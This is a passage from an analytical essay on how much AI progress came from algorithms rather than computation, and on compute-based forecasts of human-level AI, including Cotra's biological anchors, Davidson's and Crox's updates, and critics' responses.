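| Weather, 3 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 37% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 18% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 GDT_TS points | 87% | 95% |

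The stricter test is needed because computing power and algorithms both improve with time. Suppose chess programs gain 100 Elo points a year, half from faster computers and half from better algorithms, and computing power grows tenfold every five years. A chart of rating against computing power would show an almost perfect relationship, with 500 points for each tenfold increase, though faster computers would account for only 250 of them.

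Thompson and colleagues defend the causal claim with experiments. Before asking for a computer twice as fast, US weather forecasters can run a calculation for two hours instead of the usual one and see whether the forecast improves. Organizations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which would make little sense if the machines didn't help. These are good reasons to believe computation improves performance, but they don't show how much of the historical improvement it caused.

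The stricter test gives much weaker results in most fields. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of only 93 points, and the effect on weather forecasts four to seven days ahead is not statistically significant. The test may understate the effect of computing power, because programmers can take years to make full use of a new machine.

Protein folding looks like an exception, but the result is based on only five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers Thompson and colleagues checked reported computing power. An experiment with Rosetta@home, a folding project that runs on volunteers' computers, is more informative because the program stayed the same while its computation increased. On the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase added about 0.3 points according to the article's table, or 3 percent according to its text. Either figure is less than half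 the 6.7 points in the historical trend. Much of that trend therefore probably reflects better methods, including AlphaFold's, that arrived along with more computation.

Researchers can separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware more directly by running old and new programs on both old and new machines, as hippke did with chess. Ho and colleagues describe a similar test of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, so in this case algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally.

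### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured progress by what users pay to run finished models. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. The token count matters because a reasoning model can cost less per token but more per answer. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, excluding models that had a lower score and a higher price than an earlier model.

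The cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on competition mathematics. The result for software engineering was similar but much less certain because it came from only 21 data points.

The price of using an AI model can fall because sellers accept smaller profits, because hardware gets cheaper, or because a model needs fewer operations to do as well. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computation. The researchers then divided the factor by which open-weight prices fell each year by the factor by which hardware prices fell, and estimated that algorithmic progress was about threefold a year.

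This threefold gain is what remains after the other two corrections, so it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. It also varies with model quality. Among all models, the price of reaching a score in the highest GPQA-Diamond range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

The cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the GPQA-Diamond benchmark coincided with higher spending per answer. Better algorithms made older abilities cheap, but many of the newest abilities required more computation.

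### Doubts about the yearly rate

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the estimates of 2.7-fold a year for training and threefold for running models measure different things and that their agreement is a coincidence. In his view, prices for finished models fall mostly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The small models improve as the largest ones do. They are cheap to run, but producing them depends on someone first paying for the large model.

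For training, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than tenfold, or roughly 30 percent a year. He accepts that engineers can also make training much faster on particular hardware, but those gains are limited because no chip can exceed 100 percent utilization.

Gains in hardware utilization are easy to count twice. Suppose a laboratory running at 60 percent utilization buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilization to 40 percent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 percent. Counting all the new chips as extra computation at 60 percent utilization already includes this recovery, so also calling it a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain counts it twice.

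As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could break down as

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600.

The last three factors are guesses, and Byrnes has no experience training language models. The example shows only that costs could fall a lot even if the learning algorithm improved modestly.

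One experiment suggests that better data contributed more than better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the oldest text with the newest was equivalent to using 12 times as much computation, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Together, the two changes improved efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains overlap considerably.

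Patel and Han caution that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality material. They also think better training recipes mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible. A technique that stops a huge run from failing may save no computation on a small one.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a statistical objection to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Their formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in any given year. In practice, laboratories differ, and the quality of their algorithms may affect how much data and computation they use. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the formula attributes too much of the improvement to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If those with worse algorithms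 use more data to catch up, it overestimates algorithmic progress. In one simulation with true progress of 45 percent a year, the formula gave 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second.

Whitfill found a hint that the second case is correct. In controlled experiments, the exponent that describes how quickly extra data reduces the error is about 0.37, but the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. With an exponent that low, each year's improvement looks equivalent to an enormous increase in data. Correcting it would make the estimated rate of progress about nine times slower. Applied to the overall result, that would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 6 years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the objection could be devastating.

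### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. It removed modern techniques from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation the model needed without each. Most techniques saved less than half of the computation. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017.

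The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, however. It needed 1/8 of the LSTM's computation to reach a fairly high error and 1/29 to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to the typical large run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the following savings:

| Change | Computation saved |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
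| Everything else in the study | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

Two changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. The total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, so small errors in the trend for LSTMs would change it considerably.

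If the extrapolation is even roughly right, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old algorithm serves as the baseline, and algorithms can appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. For example, if developers keep training the same kind of transformer on ever larger budgets, their models appear to become 63 percent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, because larger runs widen the gap. Their efficiency advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at a factor of two.

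The published rates therefore measure rather different things:

| Source | What stays fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Error on standard texts | 2.7× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Error, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Score on easy tests, small runs only | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, cost of running the model | 3× |
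| Epoch AI's best guess | Capability, including gains from reasoning | 10× |

Epoch AI gives an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold for its guess at the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which adds uncertainty to any forecast based on effective compute. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two models' designs are not that different. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain much of this, but Ho is not sure that they explain all of it. Direct comparisons don't settle the rate either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much capability improves each year for a fixed amount of training compute, and its highest estimate was 16 times its lowest.

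### Why the credit cannot be divided cleanly

Effective compute amounts to assuming that capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose both start at 100 and rise to 1,000:

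| Algorithms (A) | Computation (T) | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the algorithms improve first, they seem to contribute nothing, and the later increase in computation gets credit for the entire hundredfold gain. If computation grows first, each contributes a factor of ten. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives algorithms a quarter of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if either stopped improving. In this example, if computation stopped growing, better algorithms would soon bring no further benefit.

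Real algorithms probably fall between the two formulas. The transformer saved computation even on small runs, but far more on large ones. This supports the thesis that cheaper computation changes which algorithms perform best. It also means the percentages credited to algorithms include gains that researchers could not have achieved on an earlier decade's machines.

### Computation as an input to research

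Finding better algorithms also takes computation, which is one reason final training runs account for a minority of laboratories' research computing. Epoch AI reports, citing an OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.5, that some techniques help in small experiments but fail in large runs. Other techniques may look useless until someone tries them in an expensive experiment.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computation behind 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 GPUs, or to the total computation used to train GPT-2, though this count reveals little about how valuable those innovations were. For the innovations that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. Training compute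 grew fivefold each year, so such experiments should have become easier for the richest laboratories to run.

Economists ask how easily researchers and computation can replace each other. If they are good substitutes, a laboratory with few chips can hire more people to choose its experiments carefully. If they are strong complements, extra researchers soon have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found evidence for both. The two are strong substitutes in their main model, but almost perfect complements in a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Data on research spending was too limited to show which model is right. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says the extent of the bottleneck is still not publicly established.

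The answer matters more now that AI systems do some of the research, because a laboratory can run many copies of an AI researcher without hiring anyone. According to *TasteVal* (2026), AI agents approach the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on some optimization tasks, and AI companies report that agents already do a large share of their research and development. This should speed up discovery a great deal if the number of researchers was the main limit on progress, but if the limit is how many experiments can be run, the agents will compete with each other and with training runs for chips.

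In some tests, the constraint was the AI agent's ability to design experiments, rather than the number of researchers or the amount of computation. When *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent more powerful chips for a set of research projects, the average review score of the agent's papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise expected choosing good ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. Computation came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews.

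Better judgment would save computation, since a researcher who picks promising experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* tries to measure this skill separately from the ability to run experiments. Each AI system tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every system.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews whether automated research could accelerate itself through better software alone. The limited data suggest that it could not if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established that they must. According to the review, automation has not raised productivity enough for such an acceleration, though newer systems are probably getting close.

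Improving training data may be easier to automate than creating new designs. Patel and Han relay the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI systems could find better data by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. This would need less human insight, but every comparison would take another training run.

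## Forecasting human-level AI from training compute

Moravec forecast human-level AI from the speed and price of computers. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this forecast went wrong because it left out training, which even a computer as fast as a brain would need. Running a brain's worth of computation is now cheap, at about $10 an hour according to *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023). More recent forecasts therefore estimate how many operations it would take to train a human-level system, and when a developer could pay for them.

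### A lifetime of learning, or all of evolution

The simplest estimate multiplies the brain's speed by the time a person spends learning. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to reach peak productivity, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers have already gone well past that:

| Training run | FLOP | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | About 8 minutes |
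| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| Google's PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| Beam, 2026 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

PaLM could not do everything an adult can, so either the brain uses more computation than Carlsmith thought or people learn more efficiently than machines. Good evidence supports the second explanation. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens amount to about 100 lifetimes of nonstop reading, and Beam's 23.8 trillion amount to about 8,000. Training Beam took only three lifetimes of computation because it used about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, while a brain reading three words a second uses around 3 × 10¹⁴ per word.

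People also start with a good deal that evolution supplied, perhaps including a feel for faces, language and the way objects move. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore also estimated the computation in all the nervous systems that have ever lived. Animals with neurons go back about 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny, so she used the nematode worm as the average, with 10²¹ individuals alive at any moment and 10,000 FLOP/s each:

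10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

At that rate, the Grok 4 training run equals about 50 seconds of evolution.

The two totals differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Engineers could probably search for intelligence much more efficiently than evolution did, since natural populations are far larger than the search requires and survival is a noisy measure of ability. But the larger total, 10⁴¹, covers only nervous systems. A program that repeated evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment, so 10⁴¹ is not a strict upper limit.

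### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI (the "TAI" of her title), meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave most weight to estimates between the lifetime and evolution totals. These start from a neural network that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a person would process the same amount of data. That is ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for the shortcomings of 2020 designs. By the proportions usual in such designs, the network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Its training compute is

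FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the network helped. For predicting the next word, the answer comes almost at once. For running a company, it might take years. Cotra considered short horizons of up to 17 minutes, medium ones of up to about 12 days and long ones of up to 32 years. Her typical short horizon is 32 seconds, and her final estimate for short horizons corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³ examples:

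10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP.

A typical long horizon is about a year, which makes each example a million times as expensive.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes far fewer parameters, one for each of the 750 million bytes in human DNA. Cotra doubted this anchor because, by the same reasoning, a network that could learn new video games as well as a person would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, and nobody had trained one.

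She also raised the lifetime estimate a thousandfold, mainly because machines need so much more data than people. She then gave little or no weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since someone would probably have built transformative AI if so little were enough. This left the following estimates, all for the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
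|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

(Later accounts differ. One puts evolution at 10⁴⁵, and another swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.)

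The Chinchilla rule, which researchers discovered two years later, gives a check on the short-horizon figure. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, and

6 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP.

The agreement is encouraging, but it supports only the estimate of how much compute it takes to train a network of that size. It doesn't address whether human-level AI needs a network that large. The training run would also require 20 times as much text as Epoch AI estimates is publicly available and usable.

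The weights are judgments, and the horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. In a simple case she described, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. Some researchers told her that predicting what comes next would account for nearly all the training compute, because the skills it teaches carry over to longer tasks. The success of language models since then favors their view, although developers now add reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

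### From a requirement to a date

To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra forecast how much computation a developer could buy and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her model gives the rates:

| Factor | Rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2 years after 2025 | 1% of the largest country's GDP |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | About a millionfold gain |
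| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | Depends on the anchor |

She expected spending to rise quickly until 2025, when the largest run would cost $1 billion and a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run on record from that year, Grok 4's, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would have cost about $940 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. The forecast was close even though it was made five years ahead and the compute used by the largest run grew more than a thousandfold in that time.

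Professional forecasters predicted spending much less accurately, even though they were forecasting over a shorter period. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports predictions from the XPT, a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million.

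The medium-horizon anchor shows how the rest of the calculation works. With algorithms doubling in efficiency every two years, its requirement falls from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 to about 5 × 10³³ in 2025. That is 13 million times the computation Cotra expected developers to afford by then. Spending, prices and algorithms together close the gap by

1.41 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.6-fold a year,

so it takes about 17 years, until 2042. Her full model gives a later date because growth slows as each factor nears its limit and because the higher anchors also count. The results were an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

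### Why small differences in growth matter so much

In 2020 the largest training runs were about twelve orders of magnitude short of the middle of Cotra's range. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, closing that gap takes

12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Basis | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Starting rate in Davidson's 2023 model | 30 |
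| 3.6× | Alexander's figure for the old forecasts | 22 |
| 10.7× | Alexander's figure from Epoch AI data | 12 |
| 36× | The same, but with algorithms improving tenfold a year | 8 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's current best guess for algorithmic progress, which includes gains from reasoning. Starting in 2020, the four rates give forecast dates of 2050, 2042, 2032 and 2028.

The long-horizon anchor requires seven orders of magnitude more training compute than the short-horizon one. That increase takes nearly 13 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year and about 7 years if it grows 10.7-fold. The choice of anchor therefore matters less when growth is faster, but it still shifts the forecast by years.

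Uncertainty about algorithms also makes it hard to say how far AI has come. The table below converts the Grok 4 run into the FLOP of 2020, assuming five years of steady algorithmic progress at different rates:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP | Highest anchor passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 2 × 10²⁷ | None |
| 2× | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | Lifetime |
| 3× | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | Lifetime |
| 10× | 5 × 10³¹ | Short horizon |
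| 50× | 1.6 × 10³⁵ | Medium horizon |

Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for the current rate runs from 2 to 50, which covers everything from the lifetime anchor to the medium-horizon anchor. Grok 4 did not bring about change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor at any of the last four rates, but against the medium-horizon anchor only at the highest rate.

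### Davidson's extension

Cotra treated progress as steady until transformative AI arrives. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson added the effect of AI that can do part of the work before then. He asked what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily perform, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means organizations could make the necessary changes within a year and profit from them.

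Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to perform a fifth of them would take 1/10,000 of that. Going from the lower requirement to the higher would take nearly six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. He expected growth to speed up along the way, because the prospect of profit would attract investment and AI would take over some of the research on chips and algorithms. He estimated that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3-fold. This modest initial speedup would compound, since faster research would lead to AI that could automate more of the work.

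*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports that this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The central scenario in the model's online version reached full automation of the economy around 2040.

### The 2025 update

In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, which implied that effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year instead of 2.5-fold. This change moved the forecast date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

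Crox also lowered the model's setting for the computation that full automation would need. He guessed that the best models of 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1 percent of tasks to all of them would take a millionfold increase in effective compute. Working up from the 2024 models, Crox arrived at 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms, 1/5,000 of the earlier setting. This change alone moved the date to 2032.

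Together, the two changes gave a forecast of late 2028. Crox then added a gradual slowdown in growth, since training runs would otherwise cost hundreds of billions of dollars soon after 2030. His central scenario put full automation in 2027 or 2028, his aggressive one in 2026 and his conservative one in 2035, with an average of about 2030. The aggressive scenario now looks too early. In the central one, AI could automate at least 20 percent of AI research by the end of 2026, which is consistent with AI companies' reports that agents already do a large share of that research.

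Crox extrapolated his lower requirement from what existing models could do, so he did not have to choose a biological anchor such as the brain. His forecast instead relies on a rough guess about how much research AI could already automate. His conservative scenario assumed that AI could already automate 1 percent of tasks and that the gap to full automation was wider, which raised the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP.

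### Was one parameter to blame?

The blogger Scott Alexander concluded in 2026 that Cotra's model was sound but that one bad estimate had made its forecast wrong. Cotra had foreseen the importance of scale and the boom in spending, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year. They actually became about three times as efficient each year.

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve directly on a narrow test but can't yet measure progress towards transformative AI that way. Alexander argues that the adjustment should have gone in the other direction, because harder tasks had more room for progress than matching AlexNet, which had become easy and had few improvements left to find. Cotra had acknowledged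 spending less time on this part of the model than on any other.

On Alexander's figures, the diagnosis is mostly right. Growth was 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, and the algorithmic error explains 77 percent of the difference on a logarithmic scale. However, Davidson's original settings gave 2.5-fold growth. Measured from 2.5, the algorithmic error explains only 57 percent, and most of the rest comes from underestimating how fast training runs would grow.

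Alexander also credits the new date of 2030 to Epoch AI's growth figures, but Crox got only to 2034 using those figures alone. The rest of the change came from lowering the training requirement. So at least two important inputs were wrong, or at any rate very different from those behind today's dates. The threefold figure for algorithms is uncertain, since some of the measured gain appears only on large training runs.

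Treating the growth rates as fixed made Cotra's forecast look more certain than it was. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had pointed this out before the error became obvious. He preferred a range of possible rates, and his version of the model had a median forecast of 2036. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

### Does biology say anything about the algorithm?

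In 2021, Yudkowsky rejected the whole method of forecasting AI from biological computation. He argued that the computation in a brain, or in evolution, is the amount that one particular process happened to use. Another process might need far more or far less, and researchers can't tell from biology which one they will find or when. Similarly, nobody could build an airplane in 1900 and many people could in 1920, but nobody could have predicted that timing by weighing birds.

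He did offer one biological comparison, with some embarrassment. He thought the training requirement should lie somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which a capable learner makes the most of its experience. New ideas would move AI towards the childhood end. But the range, from 10²⁴ FLOP for childhood to 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution, is far too wide to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Even if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it will take more than 16 years to get from one end to the other.

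Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. She did not claim that developers would build transformative AI by the route she modeled, or that her compute estimates settled the date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the weaknesses people had identified but still found the method useful for setting rough limits. This defense is reasonable, though a range that covers most of the century is little help in planning for the next ten years.

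Yudkowsky's predictions have a mixed record since 2021. He expected a new approach to overtake the existing one and make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant. Instead, most of the progress came from scaling up and refining neural networks, as she had assumed. But he also expected AI to arrive well before 2050, and nearly everyone in the debate has since shifted toward earlier dates. Alexander points out that Yudkowsky's reasoning allowed for AI to arrive early through either a new approach or quick success with deep learning, and the second seems to be happening.

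His claim that the anchors carry no information is harder to judge, because nobody will know how much compute is needed to train human-level AI until someone builds it. Even then, a match with one of the six anchors would be weak evidence that biology was a good basis for the estimate, since the anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude.

### Is it only Moore's law?

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restates Moore's law. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to repeat evolution, so the details of the anchors add little.

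This is a good criticism of the model's later dates. Cotra allowed for about six orders of magnitude of improvement in computation per dollar after 2025, roughly three from higher spending, and two to five from better algorithms. Falling hardware prices therefore account for about half of the growth available by 2100, and the model can't reach the highest anchors without them.

Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute since 2010, and cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a quarter. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, it will have taken only a few more years of falling prices, rather than decades.

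Nostalgebraist also pointed out, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast relied largely on one study of image recognition, and he complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. The algorithmic forecast turned out to be the input that mattered most.

### Did reasoning break the model?

A critic who replied to Alexander in 2026 argued that the new approach Yudkowsky expected had already arrived. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much as GPT-4. The improvement came largely from letting models reason at length before they answer. That changed the relationship between computation and performance that Cotra's forecast relied on.

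Alexander had considered whether reasoning could explain an error of this size and judged it too small a change. Another reader agreed, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person and that reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently.

The evidence supports the critic's view that reasoning is important. Since reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen more than twice as fast as the scores of models without reasoning. A forecast based on training compute alone would not have predicted that difference. But reasoning models are still large neural networks trained mainly on text, and they also improve with more computation, so they are hardly a fundamentally different technology. A forecaster can include reasoning by counting it as algorithmic progress, as Epoch AI does in its tenfold estimate, but this makes the growth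 rate much less certain.

The same critic objected to averaging the anchors. In an ordinary rough estimate, errors partly cancel. If five independent inputs are each wrong by about a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by a factor of

2^√5 ≈ 4.7.

But averaging doesn't help if the method for choosing the inputs has no connection to the truth, and the critic saw no reason why the number of nematodes should affect when people build AI. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the median. This supports only the median. The part of Cotra's forecast whose accuracy mattered most to readers in 2020 was the low probability of transformative AI before 2030, which depended heavily on the small weight she gave to the lowest anchors.

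Alexander wrongly rules out the short-horizon anchor. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in each training example, so a model trained on short examples might still be able to work for days. Alexander instead treats the horizon as the length of the tasks a trained model can complete, and he rejects the anchor because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds but is not yet human-level. Assuming threefold algorithmic progress, the Grok 4 run was also about 80 times short of the 10³¹ FLOP that this anchor requires.

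### Forecasts in 2026

According to Alexander, current estimates range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates coming mainly from people who think existing methods will fail. The forecasts refer to different events, such as transformative AI, AI that can perform every cognitive task, and full automation of the economy, which could arrive years apart.

Extrapolating training compute still suggests human-level AI by about 2030. Assuming algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the Grok 4 run was worth 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. The medium-horizon anchor is about 250,000 times higher. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, training runs would reach that anchor in a little over five years, by late 2030, and the long-horizon anchor by about 2034.

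Both dates assume that growth continues at its recent rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, far faster than the 1.4-fold annual growth Cotra expected after 2025. But if spending on the largest run started at $1 billion in 2025 and grew 3.4-fold a year, it would reach 1 percent of US GDP, about $300 billion, around 2030. After that, progress would depend mostly on cheaper chips and better algorithms. Compute-based forecasts therefore put a lot of probability on human-level AI arriving in the next few years and spread the rest over many later years.

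Other forecasters now extrapolate directly from what AI can do. The research organization METR measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take people. When Alexander wrote, the best models were approaching day-long tasks, and they have since reached them. The AI Futures team, which forecasts AI progress, guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. This approach doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power, but it still depends indirectly on computation, because the trend in task length may not continue if growth in computation slows.
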